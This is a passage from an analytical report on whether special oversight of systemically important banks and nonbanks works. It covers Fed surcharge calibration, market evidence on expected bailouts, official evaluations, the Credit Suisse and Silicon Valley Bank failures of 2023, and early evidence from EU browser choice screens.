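Besides comparing banks, economists can model what a capital surcharge should achieve, or use market prices to estimate what investors expect to happen to a designated bank.

### How large a surcharge should be

In 2015 the US central bank published its reasoning on the size of the surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* sets the surcharge so that the expected damage from a designated bank equals that from a reference bank, which is large but not designated:

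*designated bank's probability of failure × its damage = reference bank's probability of failure × its damage*

To turn this into a capital requirement, the Fed had to estimate how quickly extra capital makes failure less likely. It took the yearly returns of the 50 largest US bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and fitted a curve to the worst 5% of them:

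*return = 2.18 × ln(percentile) − 4.36*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. On this curve, a bank loses at least 4.4% of its risk-weighted assets in one year out of 100, and at least 9.4% in one year out of 1,000. The Fed assumes that a bank fails when losses push its capital ratio down to some fixed point. That point and the ordinary capital requirement both cancel out of the calculation, which leaves:

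*surcharge = 2.18 × ln(designated bank's damage ÷ reference bank's damage)*

For a bank whose failure would do four times as much damage as the reference bank's, the surcharge is 2.18 × 1.386, or about 3.0% of risk-weighted assets. On the fitted curve, a reference bank that can lose 6.4% of its risk-weighted assets before failing would fail in one year out of 250. With three points more capital, the designated bank can lose 9.4% and fails in one year out of 1,000, a quarter as often. If it has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs about €15 billion of extra capital. The Fed's 99% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about 1.9 to 2.4, so the surcharge could be from 2.6% to 3.3%.

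The choice of reference bank affects the surcharge much more than this statistical uncertainty does. JPMorgan Chase had a Basel score of 473 at the time. Measured against a hypothetical bank at the 130-point cutoff, it needed a surcharge of 2.5% to 3.2%. Against the highest-scoring undesignated US bank, the range was 4.2% to 5.5%, and against a typical bank with $50 billion in assets it was 9.6% to 12.4%. The right choice depends on how much expected damage the public should tolerate from one bank, which the formula does not determine. The Fed chose the 130-point bank, the most lenient of the options, and then set the surcharges towards the lower end of the range.

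The Fed chose a stricter reference point for the second score that US G-SIBs must calculate. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six US banks now face higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method. The Fed's proposed changes to the second score could narrow the gap. In December it was still preparing to finalize them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

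The Federal Reserve acknowledges weaknesses in its data. Losses big enough to bring down a giant bank are rare, so the estimate is least certain for the most dangerous banks. Other weaknesses would make the calculated surcharge too low. Failed banks drop out of the sample, and government rescues prevented some losses. The damage from a failure also probably grows faster than a bank's score, while the formula assumes that the two grow in proportion. Rules introduced since the crisis may have made large losses less likely, which would make the calculated surcharge too high. The Fed assumed that this roughly offset the effect of past rescues on the data, but it could not check. *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (Jiron, Passmore and Werman, 2021) proposes a new way to estimate the link between capital and failure.

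The Financial Services Forum (2025), which lobbies for the largest US banks, argues that surcharges should now be lower because G-SIBs also have to issue loss-absorbing debt. The Forum multiplies their probability of failure by 0.7 and the damage from a failure by 0.9. In the Fed's formula, those two factors would lower every surcharge by about one percentage point. Such debt plausibly reduces the damage, since the authorities can use it to restructure a failed bank. But it makes failure less likely only if the lenders expect to bear losses and therefore restrain the bank.

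The formula also assumes that a bank's returns do not depend on how much capital it holds, so it leaves out moral hazard. Suppose the designated bank in the example took more risk because its lenders felt sure of a rescue, and every loss became a third larger. The bank would then fail in about one year out of 340 instead of one in 1,000, which would remove roughly two-thirds of the surcharge's benefit. The Fed's method gives the right surcharge if the bank's behaviour stays the same, so it can't show whether designation works when a bank responds by changing its behaviour.

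### When one failure causes others

The Fed treats the damage from a bank's failure as a fixed number, although much of the damage depends on which other banks fail next. Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner (2016) simulated such chains of failures in *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk*. In their model, companies borrow from banks to pay wages to households, and banks borrow from one another. When a company defaults and the loss exceeds a bank's capital, the bank fails. Every bank that lent to the failed bank then loses the entire loan, which may bring down more banks.

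They ran this economy with the older Basel II requirement of 2% common equity, then with 4.5% plus the G-SIB surcharges. Losses were barely lower under the stricter rules, and up to 20 banks still failed in one chain. They also tried taxing each loan between banks in proportion to the expected system-wide loss it added. This almost eliminated large losses, because banks looked for lenders whose loans did not add to the danger. The tax would be hard to introduce, since central banks would have to record transactions as they happen. *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks* (2014), an earlier paper on the tax, points out that the Bank of Mexico already does this for several markets.

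Doubling or tripling the surcharges reduced losses in the simulation, but it also reduced lending between banks by about the same factor and led more companies to default together. A bank that has just suffered a loss must cut its lending to get back to the required capital ratio, which leaves more companies short of cash.

The effect also depended on which banks had to hold the extra capital. When Poledna and colleagues based the surcharge only on what a bank owed other banks, the largest losses became rarer. Basing it only on what a bank had lent to other banks made medium-sized losses more common, and the largest ones remained. A bank with large debts can cause losses at many lenders, while large loans mainly put the lending bank itself at risk. Poledna and colleagues conclude that the Basel score, which they regard as based mostly on assets, does more to identify vulnerable banks than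 those that endanger others.

Several assumptions limit how far these results apply to actual G-SIBs. The simulated banks have no foreign business or derivatives, so two of the five categories in the Basel score contribute nothing to it. Lenders recover nothing from a failed bank, which exaggerates contagion. No authority restructures a failing bank, although resolution planning is the part of designation meant to limit contagion. Lending between banks was the same with the Basel surcharges as with the older rules, which suggests that the surcharges seldom constrained the simulated banks. If so, they could hardly have reduced losses. The simulation gives good reason to doubt that capital alone stops contagion, but it is weaker evidence that the actual surcharge achieves little.

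### A safer bank or a likelier rescue

The Fed also considered setting the surcharge just high enough to cancel the advantage a bank gets when lenders expect a government rescue. It rejected this approach because nobody could estimate the advantage precisely enough for individual banks. One difficulty is that the price of a bank's debt reflects both how likely lenders think the bank is to get into trouble and how likely they think the government is to rescue it.

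Credit default swaps illustrate the problem. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, and its yearly price is called the spread. Traders quote the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point of the insured debt. Leaving aside what the seller charges for bearing the risk:

*spread = chance of trouble × chance of no rescue × share of the debt lost*

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of getting into trouble in a year and a 50% chance of being rescued if it does, and lenders lose half their money without a rescue. The spread is 50 basis points. It falls to 25 if the bank becomes half as likely to get into trouble, which makes the public safer. It also falls to 25 if the chance of a rescue rises to 75%, but then taxpayers can expect to bear more of the losses and the bank has more reason to gamble. The estimates by Goel and colleagues of how much each bank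 adds to system-wide risk have the same ambiguity because they rely on market-implied default risk.

A surcharge can shrink a bank's funding advantage by making trouble less likely, even if lenders remain just as confident that the state would rescue the bank. If lenders see a 50% chance of rescue in the event of trouble, that expectation saves the bank in this example 50 basis points when its chance of trouble is 2%, but only 25 when that chance is 1%. So when the gap between G-SIBs' borrowing costs and other banks' narrows, lenders may still think a rescue is as likely as before if a G-SIB gets into trouble.

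Comparing debts of different rank can help, because subordinated lenders lose their money before senior lenders do. In the table, which extends the example, subordinated lenders lose everything if there is no rescue.

| Invented case | Senior spread | Subordinated spread |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 100 |
| Trouble half as likely | 25 | 50 |
| Rescue of all lenders more likely (three in four) | 25 | 50 |
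| Rescue of senior lenders more likely (three in four), no rescue of subordinated lenders | 25 | 200 |

The senior spread alone can't distinguish the last three cases. Adding the subordinated spread identifies the last one, but a safer bank still looks the same as one whose lenders are all more likely to be rescued. Comparing the two spreads can therefore show whether investors believe a promise to impose losses on subordinated lenders, but not whether the odds of a rescue that would protect all lenders equally have changed.

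Credit ratings separate the two beliefs more directly. Rating agencies judge a bank's own strength and also publish a rating that includes the support they expect from the state. If a bank would be BBB on its own but has an overall rating of A, the expected support is worth three notches. When the bank gets safer, its stand-alone rating rises, while a likelier rescue widens the gap between the ratings. Schich and Toader (2017) compared this gap at G-SIBs and other banks over time. They found no evidence that it had shrunk more at G-SIBs, according to Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues (2020), in *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?*

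This is fairly direct evidence that designation did not end the special treatment of G-SIBs. Expected support may still have fallen at both groups of banks. The evidence also reflects the opinions of rating agencies, which may differ from those of investors.

### How investors reacted to the lists

If a list contains information new to investors, prices should move when it comes out. Event studies estimate how the prices of a bank's shares or credit default swaps normally move with the market, and treat any other movement around the announcement as the reaction. Bellia and colleagues measured three-day reactions for 46 European banks around ten dates, from the *Financial Times* leak of 2009 to the official list of 2017.

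After the leak in November 2009, senior spreads fell by about one basis point at the listed banks and rose by about four at the others, after adjusting for the market. When the newspaper published the list again a year later, spreads rose by about four basis points at the listed banks and 19 at the others. Both gaps are statistically significant and consistent with investors thinking that listed banks were more likely to be rescued.

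However, other news seriously weakens this reading. The Irish debt crisis was worsening in November 2010, and Ireland asked for a rescue later that month. The crisis probably hurt weaker European banks more than the very large banks on the leaked list, and adjusting for the average movement of the market does not remove this difference. The comparison group is also less distinct than it looks, because 24 of the 33 banks that were not on every list later counted as systemically important in their own countries.

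The official list of November 2011 produced no clear reaction. Relative to other banks' spreads, the G-SIBs' senior spreads fell by about 13 basis points and their subordinated spreads rose by about six. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the pattern would fit a belief that only subordinated lenders will bear losses. The gap in senior spreads had reversed by the 2012 update, and later reactions were mixed. Share price reactions did not differ significantly between banks on the list and other banks on any of the ten dates.

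Share prices are harder to interpret than credit default swap prices because they also reflect expected profits. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo (2024) point out in *What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us About the Too Big to Fail Problem?* that a bank's shares may fall after it is designated because investors think a rescue has become less likely, or because they expect the new rules to cost money.

A fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence that designation reduced moral hazard. A rise is more informative, since investors must expect some benefit that outweighs the cost. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) studied about 300 banks and found such a rise when the official list came out, although many other announcements about regulation had lowered share prices. They concluded that the list had strengthened the expectation of a rescue.

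In the study by Bongini, Nieri and Pelagatti (2015), which covers 70 of the world's largest banks, the share-price reaction depends heavily on the date chosen. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo cite its finding that shares fell when the first official list appeared as evidence that the too-big-to-fail problem had declined. Bellia and colleagues cite its finding that European bank shares rose in July 2011, when the Basel Committee published its scoring method, and report that Bongini and her co-authors saw this as a sign that European governments would support their banks. Both findings can be correct, but either one alone gives the wrong idea of the study.

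Actual losses may change investors' expectations of rescue more than designation lists do. Schäfer, Schnabel and Weder di Mauro studied five cases between 2011 and 2014 in which authorities made a bank's creditors bear losses. According to Bellia and colleagues, credit default swap spreads rose afterwards, especially after the case in Cyprus. A lower expectation of rescue is a natural explanation, since the authorities had just refused to protect creditors, but investors could also have learned of new dangers at banks.

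### Fear of a crash around the $50 billion line

Few smaller banks have default swaps, which makes it hard to compare large banks with others. Only 17 of the 85 US banks that Ngo and Puente-Moncayo studied had them in 2010, so they used options on bank shares instead.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price. If that price is far below the current one, the option pays off only after a crash. The more investors pay for it relative to options that protect against smaller falls, the more they fear a crash. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo call this fear tail risk and measured it using the slope of the volatility smile, a curve that plots the volatility implied by option prices against the options' set prices.

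Tail risk at banks with less than $50 billion in assets was 64% higher on average in 2010-17 than in 2001-07, but it hardly changed at larger banks, which the Dodd-Frank Act had placed under stricter standards. Investors may have thought the stricter standards made these banks safer, or they may have taken the $50 billion threshold as a sign of which banks the government would rescue.

Ngo and Puente-Moncayo used the August 2011 downgrade of the US government's credit rating to separate these explanations. A rescue is worth less if the government is less able to pay for it, and the downgrade did not change any bank's regulation. Comparing the month before with the month after, they found a threefold increase in tail risk at banks above $50 billion and no significant change at smaller ones. Stricter rules alone would not explain why the large banks were so sensitive to the government's credit.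 But the euro area's debt crisis was also getting worse that month, and the largest US banks were more exposed to it than regional lenders.

Their other tests also point to an expectation of rescue, some more strongly than others. Tail risk did not change at $10 billion, where a much lighter set of Dodd-Frank requirements began, but requirements that light might have had no visible effect even if the stricter ones worked. Shares of banks above $50 billion rose around the time Congress passed the Act, which suggests that investors expected designation to be worth more than it cost. Schäfer and his co-authors, who used default swaps as well as shares, concluded instead that the Act had reduced the expectation of rescues. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo also found that banks above $50 billion became riskier relative to smaller ones even as their regulatory ratios improved more, as moral hazard would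 predict.

Even if investors expected the government to rescue these banks, they could have inferred this from the rescues during the financial crisis alone, without the designation. Between October 2008 and December 2009, the US government committed $205 billion of capital directly to banks, and 82% of it went to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The authorities have let 20 listed banks fail since the crisis, none of them above that size.

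The 2018 release offers a better test because it removed the designation without changing the history of rescues. If the designation had created the expectation of rescue, tail risk should have risen at the released banks. Chronopoulos and colleagues found that those banks' expected losses on the stock market's worst days did rise. But the banks also grew faster and let their capital ratios fall, so investors had reason to consider them riskier whether or not they thought a rescue had become less likely. A researcher would need to check whether tail risk rose by more than these changes could explain.

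### Estimates that hold a bank's own risk constant

Several researchers have tried to measure how much lenders expect a rescue, after allowing for the bank's own risk. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016) looked at how strongly a bank's bond prices respond to its risk, because lenders who expect a rescue should care little about that risk. Ngo and Puente-Moncayo report that this study found that the too-big-to-fail problem remains, but they object to its method because a healthy bank's lenders have little reason to watch its risk even if they expect no rescue.

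Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016) compared options on individual banks with options on an index of the whole financial sector. During the crisis, insurance against a crash of the sector was extraordinarily cheap relative to insurance against crashes of individual banks. They attribute this to investors expecting a rescue of the sector as a whole. The price gap is good evidence that investors expected the state to help, but it can't show whether they expected more help for designated banks than for others.

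In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu compared what the largest US banks paid to borrow before and after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. They found that, at the same estimated risk of insolvency, these banks paid much more after the failure, and inferred that investors thought a rescue much less likely than before. Their estimate depends on a model that derives a bank's risk of insolvency from market data. It also includes the effects of everything else that changed after Lehman failed, such as the resolution rules, so it does not isolate the effect of designation.

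Sarin and Summers (2016) used several market measures to ask whether large banks had become safer. According to Puente (2020), in *Implicit and Explicit Government Guarantees and Their Impact on Bank Risk*, they found that the banks' risk had risen since the crisis. The rise does not necessarily mean that regulation failed, because a lower expectation of rescue would make a bank look riskier to investors even if its own condition had improved. If Berndt and her co-authors are right, part of the rise could be good news. The rise could also have come from investors valuing the banks' future profits less, which would leave less market value to absorb any given loss.

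The conflict between the findings of Berndt and her co-authors and those of Ngo and Puente-Moncayo is harder to resolve. One study looks at lenders and the other at shareholders, but this difference doesn't explain the conflict, because shareholders lose their money before lenders do. Investors who expected the state to make lenders bear losses would hardly expect it to protect shareholders. The results would be consistent if investors thought that large banks had become safer and rescues less likely, but then the sharp reaction to the US downgrade would need another explanation, such as the euro crisis.

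There is fairly good evidence that investors still expected more help for large banks than for small ones, but the evidence that designation itself raised this expectation is weak. Prices from calm years are unlikely to resolve this question, because lenders have little reason to think hard about a rescue until a large bank is close to failing.

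## Official evaluations and the bank failures of 2023

In 2021 the FSB finished its evaluation of the reforms for systemically important banks, the broadest official attempt so far to find out whether they work. In March 2023 lenders learned what the authorities would do with a G-SIB that was about to fail.

### How the FSB judged its own reforms

A working group from the FSB's member institutions carried out the evaluation, and six academics commented on the methods. Central banks and supervisors were therefore assessing rules they had largely written and applied themselves.

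Nobody can observe moral hazard or systemic risk directly, so the group looked for the effects that successful reforms would have. Lenders would charge the big banks more and pay closer attention to their risks. The banks would hold more capital, earn lower profits and lose some business to competitors.

The FSB reported many of these signs in its 2020 consultation report. The average ratio of Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets at G-SIBs rose from about 12% in 2011 to about 16% in 2018, well above the level at other banks. The FSB also examined 13 large bank failures from the Japanese crisis of the 1990s and the crisis of 2007-08. In a quarter of them, losses and recapitalisation costs together exceeded 15.3% of risk-weighted assets. At the end of 2018, 46 of the 58 systemically important banks in the comparison had enough equity and suitable debt to cover losses and costs of that size.

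Whether big banks' advantage in borrowing costs has fallen depends on the starting point. Several methods showed it falling after 2012, but it was still at least as large as before the crisis. The fall is measured from the years just after the rescues, when the advantage was unusually large. It would probably have shrunk from that level without any reform.

A comparison within banking groups is more persuasive. Many resolution plans impose losses on lenders to a group's holding company, while its operating banks stay open and pay their debts. If lenders believe such a plan will be followed, insurance against default should cost more for the holding company than for the operating bank. This difference in cost widened from 2014. Because both companies belong to the same group, a change in the group's overall health can't easily explain the widening. The result suggests that investors had come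 to expect losses for the holding company's lenders, but it doesn't suggest that they had ruled out a rescue in a wider crisis.

### Attribution and the net benefit

The group used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the reforms from other changes, comparing G-SIBs, banks of national importance, banks under only some of the extra rules, and the rest, before and after the start of 2012. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. For instance, the modelled chance of default fell from 0.9% to 0.6% at G-SIBs and stayed at about 0.9% elsewhere, but even that difference could be due to chance.

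The FSB didn't try to isolate the effect of capital surcharges or closer supervision on systemically important banks, because other banks had also faced higher capital requirements and better supervision. It tried to isolate only the effect of resolution reforms, using an index that scores each country from 0 to 1 on how fully it has adopted them. Big banks had a smaller funding advantage in countries with higher scores, but this is a correlation, and the countries also differ in other ways, so the reforms may not be the cause.

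One headline claim in its executive summary also overstates the data. The summary says that market-based measures of systemic risk "have fallen", but then explains that they were broadly stable from 2000 to 2019 except during the financial crisis. They fell from their crisis peak to roughly their pre-crisis level.

The FSB estimated the present value of the reforms' benefits at 0.30% of GDP, or about $216 billion across its members' economies, and of their costs at 0.09%, or about $65 billion. It used a Basel Committee framework in which higher capital ratios make crises rarer but make loans more expensive, which reduces investment. It made several cautious assumptions, for example that banks pass the whole cost on to borrowers and that borrowers never switch to a cheaper lender.

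But the framework assumes that more capital leads to fewer crises, which the evaluation did not observe at the designated banks. If extra capital were only 30% as effective as the framework assumes, the benefit would fall to 0.09% of GDP, equal to the cost. The estimate is a reasonable measure of what the reforms are worth if they work, but it does not test whether they work.

### From consultation to verdict

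The FSB received 28 written responses to the consultation. In an earlier call for feedback, industry respondents tended to find it credible that the authorities would impose losses on creditors. Academics had more doubts, especially about a crisis that hits many banks at once.

The final report of March 2021 kept the main findings. The FSB (2021) said in its announcement that the indicators had "moved in the right direction", while the preface states that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk. The evidence better supports the announcement's wording. Banks had coped with the strain of the pandemic, but the FSB acknowledged that this was partly due to unprecedented government and central bank support. Because the state was supporting the whole economy, the pandemic can't show whether big banks would survive without state help.

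The FSB also reported that countries had not finished their resolution reforms, that banks and authorities disclosed too little about how a resolution would work, and that risk might have moved to lenders outside banking. According to the earlier consultation report, which was more specific about the obstacles, planning for how to fund a bank during resolution was at an early stage in many cases, and only a few countries had worked out how to value a failing bank's assets quickly.

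In the few actual cases since 2016, the authorities had resolved three banks of national importance, but governments had supported five others with public money. Hellwig argued in his response that important gaps remained in funding, valuation, cross-border resolution, government backstops and the politics of resolution. Three years later, Swiss officials faced nearly all of these problems in one weekend.

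### A designation council without an evaluation

The United States had an earlier chance to plan an evaluation. Before FSOC had designated any nonbank company, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FSOC had no plan to evaluate comprehensively whether designations reduce threats to financial stability (*Financial Stability*, 2012). GAO recommended a framework that would set a baseline, measure the effects on the companies and the wider economy, and document the method.

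GAO closed this recommendation as implemented after FSOC issued its December 2019 guidance. The guidance required the Council to weigh the expected costs and benefits before designating a company, and GAO reasoned that this would also provide a baseline for later assessment. But the Council designated no companies under that guidance and removed the requirement in 2023, so it never produced the baseline. Even if it had, a forecast could not replace a later assessment of what actually happened.

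FSOC reviewed its four designations every year to assess whether each company could still threaten the financial system, but a company may have become safer for reasons unrelated to its designation.

A second GAO review, *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), found that FSOC had carried out three internal evaluations since 2013 but still had no process for deciding what to evaluate or when. FSOC officials said that each new chair typically reviews processes and priorities, but GAO did not accept this as a systematic approach. It recommended regular, comprehensive reviews of FSOC's effectiveness. The Treasury partly agreed, and the recommendation was still open in March 2026.

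CIGFO, the council on which the member agencies' inspectors general sit, covered December 2019 to July 2024 in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). FSOC's committee on nonbank designations did not meet in that time, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that this was because it had not selected any company for designation. The inspectors general accepted that other committees were monitoring risks, and suggested changing the charter so that the committee would have to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

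The auditors had also set out to judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate for responding to threats, but they dropped the question because the Council proposed new guidance in March 2026, before they had reported. Frequent rule changes make a regime hard to evaluate, even for auditors who can question its staff.

### How GE Capital, AIG and Prudential left

By 2018, all four designated nonbank companies had left the regime (Congressional Research Service, 2025). MetLife had its designation overturned in court, and the other three persuaded the Council to rescind theirs.

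GE Capital changed the most. When FSOC designated it in July 2013, it was the largest issuer of commercial paper (short-term corporate debt) in the US market, with $43 billion outstanding. Money market funds held much of this debt. FSOC feared that distress at GE Capital would cause losses at those funds and start a run on them, which could cut off funding to large banks.

Over the next three years GE Capital sold most of its businesses. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) records that the company's total assets had fallen by more than half, that it had moved away from short-term funding and that it no longer lent to US consumers or small businesses. According to GE, GE Capital's loans and leases had shrunk from $277 billion to $72 billion. FSOC rescinded the company's designation on 28 June 2016.

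Supporters of the Dodd-Frank Act treated GE Capital's release from designation as proof that the law was working as designed. Dennis Kelleher, president of the campaign group Better Markets, said so in its *FSOC’s De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank Proves Financial* (2016). The timing partly supports him. GE Capital began meeting staff of the Council's members in early 2015 to discuss what it intended to sell and how far the sales would reduce the risk it posed. It announced the plan in April 2015 and asked for its release less than a year later, so its managers plainly had the designation in mind.

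GE also had its own reasons to sell. It presented the sales as part of a plan to become a more focused industrial company, according to ABL Advisor's *GE Capital Receives Approval for Rescission of SIFI Status* (SIFI stands for systemically important financial institution). It had also been shrinking its finance arm since the crisis, when that arm's fragility had threatened the whole group. Without designation, GE might have sold the same businesses more slowly or sold fewer of them, but there is no similar undesignated company to compare it with.

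The other designated companies provide a little more evidence. MetLife announced in January 2016 that it would separate much of its US retail business, and its chief executive cited the burden of designation. Two of the four designated companies therefore shrank at least partly because of designation. AIG had done most of its shrinking before 2013 to repay its 2008 rescue, and the Council released it in 2017.

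The Council released Prudential from designation in October 2018 even though the company had not shrunk, so the release reflects a change in the Council's judgement more than a change in the company. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that a detailed analysis had found no significant risk that Prudential could threaten financial stability, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases 'Too-Big-to-Fail' Label on Prudential* (2018). The Council's report acknowledged, however, that a failure could cause big problems for Prudential's counterparties in securities lending and derivatives, according to ThinkAdvisor (2018). The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform (2018) called the release a mistake.

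GE Capital seems to be the best evidence that designation can give a firm an incentive to become less dangerous, because the company knew what it had to do and could expect to be released from designation for doing it. I would count it as a partial success in changing a firm's conduct. The effect on the public also depends on who bought the company's assets. Wells Fargo, a G-SIB, bought more than $30 billion of GE Capital's commercial loans and leases. It funded them with deposits that were less likely to run than commercial paper, but the purchase enlarged a bank that was already too big to fail.

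### Credit Suisse: on the list and within the rules

Credit Suisse was on every G-SIB list from 2011 to 2022, so the selection process had correctly identified it as systemically important. At the end of 2022 its highest-quality capital was 14.1% of risk-weighted assets. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss central bank and the financial supervisor, FINMA, said publicly that the bank met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Four days later they announced its sale to UBS for 3 billion Swiss francs.

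Customers lost confidence in Credit Suisse after years of scandals and losses, and withdrew 138 billion francs of deposits, more than a third of the total, in the last quarter of 2022. A second run began in March 2023. The central bank lent Credit Suisse up to 168 billion francs, part of it guaranteed by the government. The government also promised UBS up to 9 billion francs to cover losses on some of Credit Suisse's assets. UBS gave up this guarantee in August 2023 without using it, so taxpayers paid nothing, but they had carried a very large risk.

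Supervision of Credit Suisse failed in part, although FINMA inspected the bank often. In its review of December 2023, FINMA counted 108 on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 points for the bank to act on. FINMA argued that it had reached the limits of its legal powers, and asked for the power to impose fines and for rules that make individual managers accountable. In December 2024, the Swiss parliament's commission of inquiry placed the main responsibility on the bank's managers, but criticised FINMA for granting the parent bank extensive relief from capital requirements in 2017. The commission found that the bank would have fallen short of the requirements in its last years without that relief.

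Oversight clearly failed to change Credit Suisse's conduct. Supervisors kept finding the same kinds of weakness, and the bank did not correct them. Its capital ratio gave little warning because the ratio reflects past losses, while the bank's problem was that clients doubted its future.

Credit Suisse's rescue imposed losses on some investors, but not through the resolution process that the reforms intended. The Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution that would have turned the bank's loss-absorbing bonds into shares, and the FSB concluded in October 2023 that this had been a workable alternative to the sale to UBS. The authorities chose the sale because they feared that a resolution would further disrupt markets already under strain. Shareholders lost most of their money, and holders of about 16 billion francs of the riskiest bonds lost everything. Senior lenders lost nothing, so anyone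 who had expected the state to protect a G-SIB's senior lenders was right in this case.

In 2021 the FSB inferred from prices and plans that resolution was becoming credible. That the authorities with one of the most developed plans preferred not to use it casts some doubt on this conclusion. The plan may still have helped, since the threat of resolution presumably made shareholders and UBS more willing to agree to the sale.

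### Silicon Valley Bank: too small for the strictest rules

Silicon Valley Bank failed nine days before the sale of Credit Suisse. It had about $210 billion in assets, so on size alone its Basel score would have been around 20, far below the 130 points that put a bank on the list of global systemically important banks. US rules placed it in the lightest of the four tiers for banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

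The bank had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the unrealised losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity, but it did not have to deduct them from its capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, many of them from technology companies whose investors talked to one another. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and they had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when the authorities closed the bank.

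On 12 March the US authorities used an exception for systemic risk to protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including the uninsured. They were worried less about firms that had lent to the bank than about depositors at other banks with similar bond losses. Hellwig had this kind of danger in mind when he objected to considering banks one at a time. The selection of firms for oversight failed here because tests of size or direct connections don't detect a weakness shared by many medium-sized banks.

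Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank also failed in practice. An April 2023 review by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was as it grew and had not pressed hard enough on the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The rules also lagged behind the bank's growth, so its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024.

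Barr attributed part of the failure to the loosening of rules after the 2018 law. He estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed to hold in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, so it would have had to hold more cash or use safer funding. This probably would not have saved it, since hardly any bank can pay out a quarter of its deposits in one day. His claim that supervisors had become less assertive is harder to check, because it relies heavily on interviews with the staff whose work was under review.

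FSOC had already made recommendations in its annual reports about interest rate risk, which underlay the bank failures. GAO suggested that the Council use the failures to examine how it follows up on such recommendations.

### One failure in 360 bank-years

Investigators in these inquiries read the confidential files and can establish who knew what and when, whereas none of the statistical studies could observe what supervisors did. An inquiry can also refute a general claim with a single case. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and still needed public support, so meeting them does not ensure that a G-SIB can do without such support.

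They are much less useful for estimating how often designation succeeds. If 30 designated banks each have a one in 250 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly one failure over 12 years is about 34%. If designation halves the yearly risk to one in 500, that chance is about 35%. A single failure in that time is therefore almost no evidence about whether designation halved the risk.

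Another difficulty is that findings can look damning in hindsight. Large banks always have faults to correct, so the 382 points that FINMA raised at Credit Suisse mean little without the figures for banks that survived. Barr's count of 31 findings is more informative because he compared it with the counts at similar banks.

### Reforms since 2023

The Swiss government concentrated on the weaknesses at Credit Suisse, which had been unable to sell foreign businesses quickly without reducing the parent bank's capital. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with its own highest-quality capital. It estimated that UBS would need about $26 billion more of this capital. The package would also give FINMA stronger powers and make senior managers accountable for their areas. UBS objected to the capital rule as disproportionate. The government sent the rule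 out for consultation that September and did not expect it to take effect before 2028.

The sale of Credit Suisse removed one bank from the G-SIB list but made UBS, the remaining Swiss G-SIB, harder to resolve. UBS's balance sheet is now roughly twice Switzerland's yearly output, and no other Swiss bank could take it over.

In the summer of 2023, US regulators proposed extending stricter rules to banks like Silicon Valley Bank. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets would have had to count unrealised losses on some of their bonds against capital and issue long-term debt that could absorb losses in a failure. The regulators did not adopt these proposals in their original form.

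In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than on processes and paperwork, and announced plans to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. The narrower focus could help, because supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank spent a long time documenting problems without forcing the bank to fix them. But the staffing studies suggest that banks are usually riskier when there are fewer supervisors, and any harm from the cuts might not show until the next downturn.

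## Evidence from designated online platforms and technology suppliers

Unlike a failing bank, a dominant search engine or app store can do harm every day while making a profit, for instance by burying its competitors' links. Outsiders can observe this as it happens. Researchers also have a better comparison than for G-SIBs, because the same company often runs the same product under different rules inside and outside the EU.

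It is still easier to count what regulators and companies produce, such as designations, fines, audit reports and new settings screens, than to measure outcomes for the people a regime should protect. These outputs can show that an authority delivered its oversight, but a regime could produce thousands of reports without making anyone safer.

| Regime | Typical outputs | Outcomes that matter |
|---|---|---|
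| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Fines, compliance reports, choice screens | Switching to competitors, traffic to their sites, prices |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Risk assessments, audits, fines | Users' exposure to illegal or harmful content |
| UK strategic market status | Designations, conduct requirements | Switching, prices, terms for business customers |
| DORA and UK supplier oversight | Designations, inspections, recommendations | Length and reach of outages at financial firms |

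### Browser choice screens

Since 7 March 2024, the DMA has required Apple and Google to ask EU users which browser they want on their phones. Apple asked people when they opened its Safari browser on an updated iPhone or iPad. Google mostly asks when someone sets up a new or reset Android device.

*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compares daily use of Firefox, a small independent browser, in the 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. Its difference-in-differences estimates show that the effect of choice screens grew slowly. In the sixth month, the screens had raised Firefox use by about 55% on Apple devices and hardly at all on Android. From the 15th month onwards, the increases were 113% on Apple devices and 12% on Android.

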